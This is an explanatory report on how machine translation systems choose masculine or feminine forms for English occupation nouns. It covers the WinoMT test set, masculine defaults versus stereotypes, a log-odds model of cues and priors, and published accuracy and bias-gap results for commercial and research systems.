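# Gender disambiguation in machine translation: telling the use of context from statistical defaults

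## Why translation into some languages forces a choice of gender

Gender disambiguation in machine translation is the task of working out whether a word for a person should be masculine or feminine in the target language when the source language has one form for both. For example, English "mechanic" can refer to a man or a woman, but Italian uses *il meccanico* for a man and *la meccanica* for a woman, so anyone translating the word into Italian has to choose a gender that the English noun doesn't specify.

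Often another word in the English text, such as "she", "himself" or "mother", indicates the person's gender. This report calls such a word a gender cue, and calls an English noun like "mechanic", which does not mark gender, an occupation noun. A good translation system should find the cue and inflect the translated noun to match, but many systems do not do this reliably. *A decade of gender bias in machine translation* (Savoldi, Bastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 papers on gender in automatic translation and found the problem in every recent generation of the technology, including large language models.

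### Where languages put gender

Linguists sort languages into three groups by how they mark the gender of people, and *Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues, 2021) applies this scheme to translation. Genderless languages such as Turkish and Finnish mark gender on little more than basic pairs like the words for sister and brother. Notional gender languages such as English and Danish show gender mainly on pronouns, though they also have such pairs, and English has a few gender-marked nouns like "actress". In grammatical gender languages such as Italian, Spanish, German and Arabic, every noun belongs to a gender class, and other words in the sentence change form to agree with it.

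The Turkish sentence *O iyi bir arkadaş* can mean either "She is a good friend" or "He is a good friend". In English, only the pronoun changes with gender. In Spanish, the pronoun, article, adjective and noun all change: *Ella es una buena amiga* for a woman and *Él es un buen amigo* for a man. Agreement in Italian extends to verbs as well, as Mohammadi (2025) notes in *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian*: "she arrived" is *è arrivata* and "he arrived" is *è arrivato*.

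For most things, a noun's grammatical gender doesn't reflect any property of the thing. The word for "moon", for example, is masculine in German and feminine in French. For people, it generally matches the person's gender, so an Italian reader takes *la bibliotecaria* ("the librarian") to be a woman.

Some English sentences, such as "The professor helped the kid", are ambiguous because they contain no cue to gender, and human translators have the same trouble with them as machines. Daphne du Maurier's novel *Rebecca* never states the gender of the cook, and the translators who put it into five languages with grammatical gender had to make the character a man or a woman. Traditional Italian grammar prescribes the masculine in such cases, a rule that remains controversial, and some writers avoid the choice with new endings such as -ə. If the source does settle the person's gender, however,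 a translation can be plainly wrong.

### One sentence worked through

In *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) tested three systems on the sentence "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books." All three translated "librarian" as *la bibliotecaria*. When the researchers replaced "she" with "he", all three produced *il bibliotecario*.

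To use the cue, a reader must first decide who "she" is. Grammar allows either person, but knowing about books is a reason to be consulted rather than to consult someone else, so "she" must be the librarian. The relation between two expressions that refer to the same person is called coreference, and finding it here takes some knowledge of the world. In other sentences, grammar is enough. In "The counselor asked the guard a few questions and praised her", "her" cannot mean the counselor, because English would then require "herself". The second step, giving the noun and its article the right form, has a definite answer only once the reader knows who the pronoun refers to.

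The Italian sentence also shows that a gender error can be undetectable from the translation alone. One of the three systems, NLLB-200, produced *L'analista ha consultato la bibliotecaria perché sa molto di libri*. *Analista* and the shortened article *l'* are the same for men and women, so the sentence doesn't show the analyst's gender. Italian also tends to drop subject pronouns, so *perché sa* is literally "because knows". Only the article and ending of *la bibliotecaria* carry over the feminine gender of "she". If the system had produced *il bibliotecario* instead, the sentence would still be correct Italian, but the librarian would be a man.

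A gender error is sometimes visible in the Spanish translation itself. In an example from *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019), the English sentence refers to a baker as "she". Google Translate made the baker male (*el panadero*) but kept a later *ella* ("she"), which then matched no one in the sentence.

### How a system arrives at a form

Modern translation systems are neural networks that produce a translation one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the network gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on the source sentence and on the tokens already produced. For a source sentence *x* and a translation consisting of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the probability of the whole translation is a product:

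p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

For the librarian, the choice of article matters most, because *bibliotecario* becomes very improbable after *la*. A modest preference for one article can lead to near-uniform output. Suppose the network gives *il* a probability of 0.6 and *la* 0.4. A system that always takes the most likely token will then produce *il* every time, rather than six times in ten. Beam search, which many systems use to keep several promising partial translations going at once, has a similar effect. The 2021 survey by Savoldi and colleagues cites a proof that beam search, unlike random sampling, skews output towards the more frequent masculine pronouns.

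The systems in question use one of two designs. In an encoder-decoder model, the encoder converts the source sentence into numbers, and the decoder produces the translation from them. Developers train such models for translation largely on sentences paired with their translations. A decoder-only model, the design behind most large language models, handles everything as one sequence. Given an instruction to translate followed by the English sentence, it continues the text in Italian. Most of its training text is not paired with translations, and translation is one of many tasks it can perform.

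Both designs rely on attention. The network represents each token as a list of numbers, and attention updates that list by mixing in information from other tokens, each with a weight. The weights add up to one, so perfectly even attention in a 13-word sentence would give each word about 0.08. Through attention, "she" can affect the translation of "librarian". In an encoder, the representation of "librarian" can include information from a pronoun that comes later in the sentence. A decoder-only model can use only earlier tokens, but the whole English sentence comes before the Italian article it produces. Both designs therefore make the pronoun available, though a given network may not use it.

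Training adjusts the network to make the translations in the training text more probable. If nearly all the mechanics in that text are *meccanici*, the network can get the gender right in nearly all cases by giving the masculine form a high probability, whether or not it uses a cue. A model's prior for a noun is the gender it favours before using any cue.

The imbalance in training text is well documented. In *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) counted occupation words in OPUS-100, which has about a million sentences for each of the languages they studied (German, Spanish and Hebrew). Masculine forms were much more frequent, especially for occupations that men dominate, and systems were more accurate on the frequent forms. Feminine forms also tend to break into more tokens, but the number of tokens did not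 help explain accuracy once the researchers accounted for frequency. Retraining one layer of the network on equal numbers of "he" and "she" sentences narrowed the accuracy gap between masculine and feminine forms, but for German and Spanish it widened the gap between stereotypical and non-stereotypical cases. Balancing the totals therefore does not by itself undo what the model has learned about particular jobs.

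Part of the imbalance comes from who is speaking. *Getting Gender Right in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that men spoke 67.39% of the sentences in the English-French portion of Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings widely used for training. *SeamlessM4T* (2023), which describes a large multilingual system, reports that masculine words predominate in most of the English datasets its developers checked.

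Text can also exaggerate real gender imbalances. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) reports that women held 38.5% of US management jobs, but only 5.18% of mentions of "manager" in a large body of web news were female. The three programs tested, which link pronouns to people, predicted no female managers. Like translation systems, they had to turn a proportion into a yes-or-no decision.

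### The WinoMT test set

Most experiments on this question use WinoMT, a set of 3,888 English sentences that Stanovsky and colleagues put together from two existing coreference tests.

Winogender, by Rudinger and colleagues, is the smaller of the two. It covers 60 occupations with two sentence templates each. In one pair, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger either "even though she knew it was too late", where "she" is the paramedic, or "even though she was already dead", where "she" is the passenger. Each template comes with "he", "she" and "they", and with either a specific second person (the passenger) or just "someone", which makes 60 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 720 sentences. The researchers asked ten people about every sentence. Individual answers matched the intended reading 94.9% of the time, and the majority answer matched it for 718 of the 720 sentences. Since people find these sentences easy,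 a system's errors on them can't be attributed to ambiguity in the English.

The remaining sentences come from WinoBias, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018) introduced in a separate paper also called *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*. Each sentence mentions two occupations from a list of 40. In some sentences, like the one about the librarian, readers need knowledge of the world to tell whom the pronoun refers to. In others, like the one about the guard, grammar is enough.

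| Gender of the pronoun | Winogender | WinoBias | WinoMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 240 | 1,582 | 1,822 |
| Feminine | 240 | 1,586 | 1,826 |
| Neutral ("they") | 240 | 0 | 240 |
| Total | 720 | 3,168 | 3,888 |

The published table swaps the first two totals, giving 1,826 masculine and 1,822 feminine, but its columns add up to the totals given above. The difference of four sentences is too small to matter.

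WinoMT also has two subsets of 1,584 sentences each. In the pro-stereotypical subset, the pronoun matches the gender usually associated with the occupation ("the housekeeper … she"), and in the anti-stereotypical subset it contradicts it ("the housekeeper … he"). Each occupation is labelled with the gender that holds most of its jobs, according to US labour statistics from 2017. Carpenters (2% women) and salespeople (48%) therefore both count as stereotypically male, while secretaries (95%) and editors (52%) both count as stereotypically female. The labels are a rough guide to what a model trained on Italian text may have learned, and a very rough one for occupations close to an even split.

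Scoring is automatic. One program matches the English occupation noun to its counterpart in the translation, and another identifies that word's grammatical gender, with occasional errors. The translation counts as correct if this gender matches the pronoun's. Apart from the neutral sentences, the scheme covers only masculine and feminine, so it reveals little about how systems treat non-binary people.

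### What a wrong form does

Machine translation sometimes turns a woman into a man, or the reverse, even when the English makes the person's gender clear. The historian of science Londa Schiebinger drew attention to the problem in 2014, after running an interview with her through a commercial translation system. The text mentioned several times that she was a woman, but the output repeatedly called her "he". More recent systems make the same kind of mistake. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) shows that in September 2025 ChatGPT translated a farmer whom the English calls "she" as the masculine *il contadino*, and a housekeeper whom it calls "he" as the feminine *la governante*.

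Misgendering a person means using language that does not reflect their gender. In their 2021 survey, Savoldi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm that can result. Representational harm affects how a group appears. Women become less visible, or appear only in the jobs where people expect them. Allocational harm concerns resources. For example, a woman who uses machine translation on her own biography gets worse service than a man, because she has to find and correct the masculine forms.

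Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured that second harm in *What the Harm?*. They had 88 people correct Google Translate's output in Italian, Spanish and German to produce a feminine and a masculine version of each sentence. On average, 250 sentences took 2 hours 27 minutes to put into the feminine and 1 hour 8 minutes to put into the masculine, and the feminine versions needed about three times as much editing. Most of the English sentences were ambiguous, with no cue to the person's gender. In one Italian set that did contain cues, the gap was smaller, but the feminine versions still took 36% more time and 58% more editing. The study covers only one system, and its sentences all refer to people in ways that require gender, as a biography or a CV would, so the effect would appear less often in ordinary text.

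Errors of this kind can be counted, but correct translations are harder to interpret. In 2024, 89.2% of US librarians were women. A system that linked "she" to the librarian and inflected the noun to match would produce *la bibliotecaria*, but so would a system that ignored the pronoun and made every librarian a woman. The correct form alone therefore doesn't show whether the system used the pronoun.

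## Explicit cues, stereotypes and masculine defaults

Before researchers can test whether a system used a gender cue, they have to agree on what counts as one. The cue must be a gendered word, such as "she" or "mother", that applies to the person the occupation noun describes. It must also establish that person's gender, not just make one gender more likely.

Published schemes make roughly the same distinction. *FairQE* (2026), which describes a system for judging translation quality, lists gendered pronouns, kinship nouns such as "uncle" and gender-marked titles as explicit cues. It classes occupation nouns, neutral pronouns and names of unknown gender as ambiguous. *ConGA* (Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti, 2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in English and Italian text, is slightly more permissive because it also accepts a gender that the context strongly implies. It marks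 "we" as feminine in "Women have been trained to think that we are overreacting", since "we" includes the speaker among the women.

### Which words settle the gender

*Investigating Failures of Automatic Translation in the Case of Unambiguous Gender* (Renduchintala and Williams, 2022) gives a clear example: "My nurse is a good father." The verb "is" makes the nurse and the father the same person, so the Italian noun must be the masculine *infermiere*. A reader needs no world knowledge to see this.

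Reflexive pronouns can be just as decisive. In "I am a nurse who can inspire herself", English grammar requires "herself" to refer to the subject of "inspire", which is the nurse. Ordinary pronouns are less constrained. In "Carlotta's dog accompanies her to kindergarten", "her" could refer to Carlotta or another girl. Linguists call the rules for what each kind of pronoun can refer to binding theory.

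The pronoun in the sentence about the analyst and the librarian is also a cue, but only for a reader who can infer that the librarian is the one who knows about books. A system that gets such a sentence wrong may have relied on a prior, or it may have used the pronoun but linked it to the analyst.

Whether a pronoun shows a person's gender also depends on how much of the surrounding text the translator has. Saunders and Olsen (2023), in *Gender, names and other mysteries*, discuss "The nurse finished his work", which earlier researchers had treated as unambiguous. On its own, the sentence suggests a male nurse. But if the previous sentence was "The technician left early", "his" may refer to the technician, and the nurse could be a woman.

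First names are weak evidence of gender rather than explicit cues. English speakers strongly associate "Jill" with women and "Bill" with men, but *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025), a study of names and academic citations, notes that "Lee" is hard to classify, that the gender associated with "Leslie" has changed over time and that the gender associated with "Andrea" varies by country. Saunders and Olsen add that given names such as "James" are also surnames. Even a full name can be ambiguous, as with the actor Taylor Lautner and his wife, who is also called Taylor Lautner.

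Language models also treat the gender of a name as a matter of degree. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) measured how feminine a model's internal representation of a name was before and after the text mentioned an occupation. Mentioning a job held mostly by women made the representation more feminine, but the shift was smaller for strongly masculine or feminine names than for ambiguous ones.

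Researchers disagree about whether a translation system should infer gender from a name. Saunders and Olsen report that *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2022) favours using the name as a proxy when nothing else marks gender. Saunders and Olsen reject this because it misgenders people whose names don't fit the usual English-language associations, and they would rather offer the user several translations. Rescigno and colleagues tag names as ambiguous unless the text gives the full name of a well-known public figure whose gender annotators can verify.

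In film subtitles, a name often appears with no pronoun in the same line to settle the gender. Saunders and Olsen searched a collection of English-French subtitles and found likely names in 42.8% of lines, gendered pronouns in 14.8%, and both in only 6.0%. In a hand-checked sample, about four in five of the lines marked as having a name did contain a person's name.

The adjective "pretty" is similar. English writers use it more often for women than for men, so "the pretty doctor" is more likely to be a woman, but the word can also describe a man. "I am a nurse" contains no gender cue, so both *Sono un'infermiera* and *Sono un infermiere* are faithful translations.

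### When following a prior is an error

If the source contains a gender cue, a form that contradicts it is a mistranslation, however common that form is in the training data. This applies to the father who is a nurse, the nurse who inspires herself and, if the sentence stands alone, the librarian.

For "I am a nurse", a system that has to produce a single gendered form can rely only on its prior. Neither form is wrong, but a system that always produces the same one will misrepresent nurses as a group. Some systems avoid the problem by showing both translations. Names and adjectives fall between explicit cues and no cue at all. A system that lets "Taylor" or "pretty" influence its choice is using information from the source, but the result is still a guess.

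Context without a cue can also affect the guess. In *You Shall Know a Word's Gender by the Company it Keeps*, Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and colleagues (2024) used DeepL to translate English words and sentences into German. DeepL made "mechanic" masculine when the word stood alone but feminine in one sentence that did not state the mechanic's gender. It also made the therapist feminine in "Kensington massage therapist jailed for sexually assaulting clients", where people in the study tended to imagine a man.

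Extra context can even strengthen a statistical default. *Does Context Help Mitigate Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation?* (2024) gave a Basque-to-Spanish system extra sentences with no information about the person's gender. On parliamentary text, where masculine forms dominate, accuracy rose to 98% for masculine cases and fell for feminine ones. A change in output after adding context therefore does not by itself show that the system found a cue.

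### Stereotypes and the masculine default

A model's prior for a noun has two parts. A stereotype is a preference tied to a particular noun, such as feminine for "nurse" and masculine for "mechanic". A masculine default is a preference for masculine forms whatever the noun. The table shows what a system would produce if it ignored the pronoun and followed only the stereotype or only the masculine default.

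| Source | Correct form | Stereotype only | Masculine default only |
|---|---|---|---|
| mechanic … he | masculine | masculine (right) | masculine (right) |
| mechanic … she | feminine | masculine (wrong) | masculine (wrong) |
| nurse … she | feminine | feminine (right) | masculine (wrong) |
| nurse … he | masculine | feminine (wrong) | masculine (right) |

For "mechanic", the stereotype and the masculine default both favour a masculine translation, so an error on "mechanic … she" does not show which one caused it. For "nurse", the stereotype favours the feminine, so a feminine translation in a sentence with "he" points to the stereotype, and a masculine translation in a sentence with "she" points to the default.

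Real systems show both. In *A Tale of Pronouns*, Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023) ran WinoMT through two models trained to follow instructions, Flan-T5 and mT0. Flan-T5 translated a nurse referred to as "he" with the feminine *la enfermera*, and a mechanic referred to as "she" with the masculine *el mecánico*. The table gives both models' accuracy from English into Spanish.

| Pronoun and usual gender of the occupation | Flan-T5 | mT0 |
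|---|---|---|
| "he", male occupation | 95% | 94% |
| "he", female occupation | 80% | 86% |
| "she", female occupation | 76% | 37% |
| "she", male occupation | 39% | 12% |

In mT0, the masculine default usually outweighed the stereotype, so the model used masculine forms even for women in stereotypically female jobs. Flan-T5 had a weaker masculine default, but stereotypes made a large difference to its translations of sentences with "she". In German, the same model was about equally accurate on women in stereotypically male occupations (68%) and stereotypically female ones (65%), so a prior measured in one target language may not hold in another.

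Sentences without a pronoun show a similar mixture. Troles and Schmid (2021), in *Extending Challenge Sets to Uncover Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, put 99 occupations into sentences such as "The X dances in the club" and translated them into German with three commercial services. They sorted the occupations into three equal groups by how closely each word was associated with feminine or masculine words in large bodies of text. In the most feminine group, 25.1% of DeepL's gendered translations were feminine, compared with 19.0% for Microsoft Translator and 17.6% for Google Translate. In the other two groups, the figure was below 2% for every service. Feminine forms were therefore much more common for stereotypically feminine occupations, but even for these, about three quarters or more of each service's gendered translations were masculine.

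Older studies found the same combination in translation into English from languages with a single pronoun for "he" and "she". *Examining Covert Gender Bias* (2021) reports that four systems translating from Turkish chose feminine pronouns only 1% to 5% of the time, yet consistently used them for nurses and beauticians. *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (2018) concludes that Google Translate chose male pronouns more often than the share of men in each job would predict. The gender makeup of the workforce therefore does not account for the default.

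### Ignored cues and outweighed cues

A simple model shows how a prior and a cue might combine. The numbers in it are invented for illustration. Let *p* be the probability that a system gives to the feminine form. The log-odds of that form are the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), which is zero when the two forms are equally likely and negative when the masculine is more likely. Suppose that

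log-odds of the feminine form = b + c

where b is the prior for the noun and c is the effect of the cue. To turn the sum back into a probability, use *p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c)).

Suppose that b is −3 for "mechanic". With no cue, c is 0 and the feminine form has a probability of about 5%. Adding "she", with c = +2, raises the sum to −1 and the probability to about 27%. The feminine form is now more than five times as likely as before, but a system that picks the more likely form still produces *il meccanico*. The output would change only if c were greater than 3.

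A system that ignored "she" completely would also produce *il meccanico*, but the probability of the feminine form would still be 5%. Because the output is the same, only the probabilities show whether the cue was ignored or outweighed. A system that ignores pronouns has to learn to use them, while one whose prior outweighs them needs a weaker prior or a stronger response to the cue.

Manna and colleagues found that Llama 2, a general-purpose language model, and TowerBase, a version of Llama 2 trained further on translation, never produced the feminine *la meccanica* for "mechanic". This result alone does not show whether "she" had no effect on the two models or an effect too small to change the translation.

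By the same arithmetic, a masculine default can make a system look better at using "he" than "she". If b is the sum of a default of −1 for every noun and a stereotype of −2 for "mechanic" or +2 for "nurse", the priors are −3 for "mechanic" and +1 for "nurse". Suppose "she" adds 2 and "he" subtracts 2, so that the pronouns are equally strong.

| Source | Default | Stereotype | Cue | Sum | Chance of feminine form | Output |
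|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mechanic … he | −1 | −2 | −2 | −5 | 1% | masculine (right) |
| mechanic … she | −1 | −2 | +2 | −1 | 27% | masculine (wrong) |
| nurse … she | −1 | +2 | +2 | +3 | 95% | feminine (right) |
| nurse … he | −1 | +2 | −2 | −1 | 27% | masculine (right) |

"He" overrides the feminine stereotype of "nurse", but "she" does not override the masculine stereotype of "mechanic". The two pronouns are equally strong cues and the two stereotypes are equally strong, so the masculine default accounts for the whole difference.

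Real networks need not add effects in this way. The effect of "she" may vary from noun to noun, and the system may connect the pronoun to the wrong person. Some evidence suggests, though, that information about gender can be present in a network without determining its output. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) examined systems that translate recorded speech, where the voice gives a clue to the speaker's gender. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict that gender from the network's internal numbers. In one encoder-decoder system, some translations had the wrong gender even though the classifier predicted the speaker's gender correctly. The researchers' explanation is that linguistic biases sometimes override the sound of the voice. However, the classifier shows only that the information was available, so the later stages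 of the network may have outweighed it or never used it.

### A test with only unambiguous sentences

Renduchintala and Williams wanted a test in which every gender error is a definite mistranslation, with no doubt about whom a pronoun refers to. An earlier paper, *Gender Bias Amplification During Speed-Quality Optimization in Neural Machine Translation* (2021), had used a few templates of this kind in two target languages. Renduchintala and Williams instead wrote a grammar of 82 rules that generates English sentences, and used binding theory to exclude any sentence with a second reading. The largest version of the test has 1,800,006 sentences.

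Each sentence contains an occupation noun and at least one cue, which the researchers call a trigger. The cues are gendered pronouns and nouns for relatives or partners, such as "sister" and "husband". Half the occupations are stereotypically male and half stereotypically female, and each occurs with cues of both genders. Examples are "That engineer is my sister" and "He is a nanny who can inspire himself".

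The researchers translated the sentences into 20 languages with four encoder-decoder models: a small and a larger version of M2M-100, mBART-50, and the OPUS-MT collection. As in WinoMT, software located the translated occupation noun and identified its gender. It then marked the translation as correct, wrong or inconclusive. The score covers only gender, so a poor translation can count as correct. In one Spanish example that the paper labels correct, a woman carpenter is translated as *carpenteria*, a misspelling of the word for carpentry, instead of *carpintera*.

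The table shows results for the larger M2M-100 model, which has 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The last two columns give the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when the occupation contradicts the gender cue instead of matching it. For example, the occupation might change from "janitor" to "nurse" with a masculine cue, or from "nurse" to "janitor" with a feminine cue.

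| Target language | Correct | Wrong | Inconclusive | Fall with masculine cue | Fall with feminine cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | 74% | 24% | 2% | 13 | 21 |
| German | 73% | 26% | 1% | 13 | 31 |
| Spanish | 63% | 20% | 17% | 12 | 27 |
| Hebrew | 57% | 31% | 12% | −2 | 28 |
| Italian | 53% | 25% | 22% | 12 | 23 |
| Urdu | 44% | 34% | 22% | −2 | 1 |

In the first version of the paper, Renduchintala and Williams (2021) reported figures from 44% for Urdu to 73% for German, with Portuguese at 72%. All these figures are now out of date, because they describe fairly small models from 2020. Size already made a difference then. The 418-million-parameter version of M2M-100 scored only 54% in German, though it matched the larger model in Urdu.

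The ranking of languages partly reflects how many translations were inconclusive, meaning that the software could not determine their gender. Without these cases, Spanish scores 76% and German 74%, while Italian rises to 68% and Urdu to 56%. The adjusted figures could mislead if inconclusive cases were more common for one gender, but they suggest that the original scores exaggerate the weakness in Italian.

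In all 20 languages, the larger M2M-100 model lost more accuracy when a feminine cue was paired with a male occupation than when a masculine cue was paired with a female one. The other models mostly followed the same pattern, with a few exceptions such as mBART-50 in Italian (a loss of 24 points for masculine cues and 22 for feminine ones). Renduchintala and Williams attribute the difference to androcentrism, the cultural habit of treating men as the norm. A masculine default combined with ordinary stereotypes would produce this difference.

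Unlike in the other languages, accuracy in Urdu barely changes with the occupation, because the model rarely produced the correct feminine form for any occupation. The small change is therefore no sign that the model used the cues well.

To test for a masculine default apart from stereotypes, the researchers also invented 22 occupation nouns, including "plumbervist" and "farper". The model was again more accurate with masculine cues than with feminine ones, which supports the idea of a general default. But the invented words were not perfectly neutral. A program had assembled them from the letter patterns of real occupations, and "nurson", which resembles "nurse", had the highest accuracy with feminine cues and the lowest with masculine ones.

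The position of the cue made little difference to accuracy. Renduchintala and Williams had expected better results when the cue came before the occupation noun, as in "He works as an engineer", because the model would usually have translated the cue already and could use its own output when choosing the form of the noun. Accuracy was about the same when the cue came later. It was slightly higher when the noun stood between two cues, but those sentences also contain more cues.

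Added adjectives had a clearer effect, with accuracy generally higher when an adjective's stereotype matched the cue. Sentences like "The nanny is my sexy sister" were translated more accurately than ones like "The nanny is my logical sister". It made little difference whether the adjective was next to the occupation noun or the cue. Matching adjectives did not help when a masculine cue was paired with a male occupation, where the priors already favoured the right answer. The 2021 version also lists verbs typically associated with women or men, such as "giggle" and "fight", but neither version reports separate results for them.

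Troles and Schmid tested the effect of verbs in their sentences without pronouns. With verbs associated with women, such as "dance", the share of feminine forms was 11.9% in DeepL and 7.5% in Microsoft Translator, compared with 6.6% and 5.2% with verbs associated with men. Google Translate showed no significant difference. Verbs had a smaller effect than occupations.

### The "pretty doctor" experiment

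In 2019, Stanovsky and colleagues used adjectives to push translations towards the right gender. In each WinoMT sentence, they put "pretty" before the noun for the person if the pronoun was feminine, and "handsome" if it was masculine. Google Translate's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 63.5% in Spanish, from 37.7% to 48.9% in Russian and from 38.4% to 42.9% in Ukrainian. For example, adding "pretty" changed the Spanish translation of "the baker" from *el panadero* to *la panadera bonita*.

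The gain does not show that the system used the pronoun. The researchers used the correct answer to choose each adjective, so the adjective gave the system a second cue to that answer. A system that ignores pronouns might have a prior of −1 for "baker". If "pretty" adds 2, the sum becomes +1 and the system produces a female baker. The result is correct because one stereotype outweighs the other, and it would be the same if the pronoun were "he". As Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge, the method is also impractical as a remedy, because someone must know in advance whom the pronoun refers to.

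Troles and Schmid later found that the choice of adjective mattered less than one might expect. They added each of 20 adjectives to every WinoBias sentence, in both the "he" and "she" versions. Ten adjectives, such as "perky", were associated with women, and ten, such as "eminent", with men. The table shows the share of feminine forms among the gendered German translations.

| Service | No adjective | Masculine adjective | Feminine adjective |
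|---|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 41.7% | 44.6% | 49.5% |
| Microsoft Translator | 35.8% | 39.3% | 42.5% |
| Google Translate | 33.2% | 37.9% | 40.1% |

Even masculine adjectives made feminine translations more common, and Troles and Schmid could not explain why. By their counts, Google Translate also became more accurate, choosing the right gender in 72% of the gendered translations without an adjective, 78% with a masculine adjective and 79% with a feminine one. They therefore suspect that Stanovsky and colleagues could have added either "pretty" or "handsome" to every sentence and still recorded an improvement.

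This later gain does suggest that the services used the pronoun. Each adjective appeared equally often with "he" and with "she", so a system that ignored pronouns would have been right about half the time with or without the adjective. More likely, the adjectives weakened the masculine default, so that "she" changed the translation in sentences where the default had previously prevailed.

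## What average accuracy scores show and hide

The adjective experiments judged translation systems by accuracy, which is also the main score researchers report for WinoMT. They usually report it with two gaps between a system's results on different groups of sentences. All three scores are averages, so they can show that a system treats men and women differently, but not which of its correct translations depended on the pronoun.

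### The three scores

Stanovsky and colleagues introduced the scores along with the test set. Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the translated noun has the pronoun's gender. The masculine-feminine gap (ΔG) is the system's score on masculine sentences minus its score on feminine ones. The stereotype gap (ΔS) is its score on the pro-stereotypical subset minus its score on the anti-stereotypical subset. Both gaps should ideally be zero. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (Saunders and Byrne, 2020) points out that a large negative gap is as undesirable as a large positive one.

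The original paper defines both gaps as differences in F1, a score that combines two rates. For masculine forms, recall is the share of masculine sentences that the system translates with a masculine noun, and precision is the share of its masculine translations that are correct. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a system translates 100 sentences with "he" and 100 with "she". It gets 80 of the "he" sentences and 40 of the "she" sentences right, and every error uses the opposite gender. It has therefore produced 80 + 60 = 140 masculine nouns and 40 + 20 = 60 feminine ones.

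| Gender | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 80/100 = 80% | 80/140 = 57% | 67% |
| Feminine | 40/100 = 40% | 40/60 = 67% | 50% |

Accuracy on the masculine sentences alone is the same as masculine recall, so the gap in accuracy is 40 points. The gap in F1 is only 17 points because overusing the masculine raises a system's masculine recall but lowers its masculine precision.

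Later papers differ on whether they compute ΔS from F1 or accuracy. Saunders and Byrne use F1 for ΔG and accuracy for ΔS, as does *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* (Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary, 2023). Iluz and colleagues use F1 for both in their study of training data and tokenization. *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020* (Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky, 2020) describes ΔS as a difference in F1 in the text but as a difference in accuracy in the results caption. *Are All Spanish Doctors Male?* (Kappl, 2025) notes that the published WinoMT code computes ΔS from accuracy, although the original paper says F1. The stereotype gaps in the original results are therefore probably differences in accuracy.

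### The results from 2019

Stanovsky and colleagues tested four commercial systems in eight languages. The first table gives their accuracy.

| Target language | Google Translate | Microsoft Translator | Amazon Translate | SYSTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 53.1% | 47.3% | 59.4% | 45.6% |
| French | 63.6% | 44.7% | 55.2% | 45.0% |
| Italian | 39.6% | 39.8% | 42.4% | 38.9% |
| Russian | 37.7% | 36.8% | 39.7% | 37.3% |
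| Ukrainian | 38.4% | 41.3% | not offered | 28.9% |
| Hebrew | 53.7% | 48.1% | 50.5% | 46.6% |
| Arabic | 48.5% | 47.3% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| German | 59.4% | 74.1% | 62.4% | 48.6% |

The second table gives the two gaps in points, with ΔG before the slash and ΔS after it.

| Target language | Google Translate | Microsoft Translator | Amazon Translate | SYSTRAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 23.4 / 21.3 | 36.8 / 23.2 | 15.4 / 22.3 | 46.3 / 15.0 |
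| French | 6.4 / 26.7 | 36.4 / 29.7 | 17.7 / 24.9 | 44.0 / 9.4 |
| Italian | 32.9 / 21.5 | 39.8 / 17.0 | 27.8 / 18.5 | 47.5 / 9.4 |
| Russian | 36.8 / 11.4 | 42.1 / 8.5 | 34.7 / 9.2 | 44.1 / 9.3 |
| Ukrainian | 43.6 / 10.8 | 46.9 / 11.8 | not offered | 22.4 / 12.9 |
| Hebrew | 7.9 / 37.8 | 14.9 / 32.9 | 10.3 / 47.3 | 20.5 / 24.5 |
| Arabic | 43.7 / 16.1 | 48.3 / 13.4 | 38.5 / 19.0 | 49.4 / 5.3 |
| German | 12.5 / 12.5 | 0.0 / 30.2 | 12.0 / 16.7 | 34.5 / 10.3 |

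Google Translate got the gender right in only 39.6% of its Italian translations. Microsoft Translator had the best result in the study, 74.1% in German. It scored equally well for men and women, a masculine-feminine gap of 0.0, but it scored 30.2 points lower for people in jobs that the other gender usually holds (the stereotype gap). SYSTRAN's Arabic translations show nearly the reverse, with a very large masculine-feminine gap and a small stereotype gap.

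The researchers also tested two leading academic models, one on French and one on German. The French model had an accuracy of 49.4%, with a ΔG of 2.6 and a ΔS of 16.1. The German model had an accuracy of 52.5%, with a ΔG of 7.3 and a ΔS of 8.4.

These figures are now out of date. In 2025, Kappl translated 288 WinoMT sentences into German and tested six systems from German into seven other languages. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, got 95.8% right in Spanish with a stereotype gap of −0.8, while Google Translate got 66.8% right with a gap of 15.6. These results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because German nouns such as *die Managerin* already show the person's gender, so a system can carry it over without using the pronoun.

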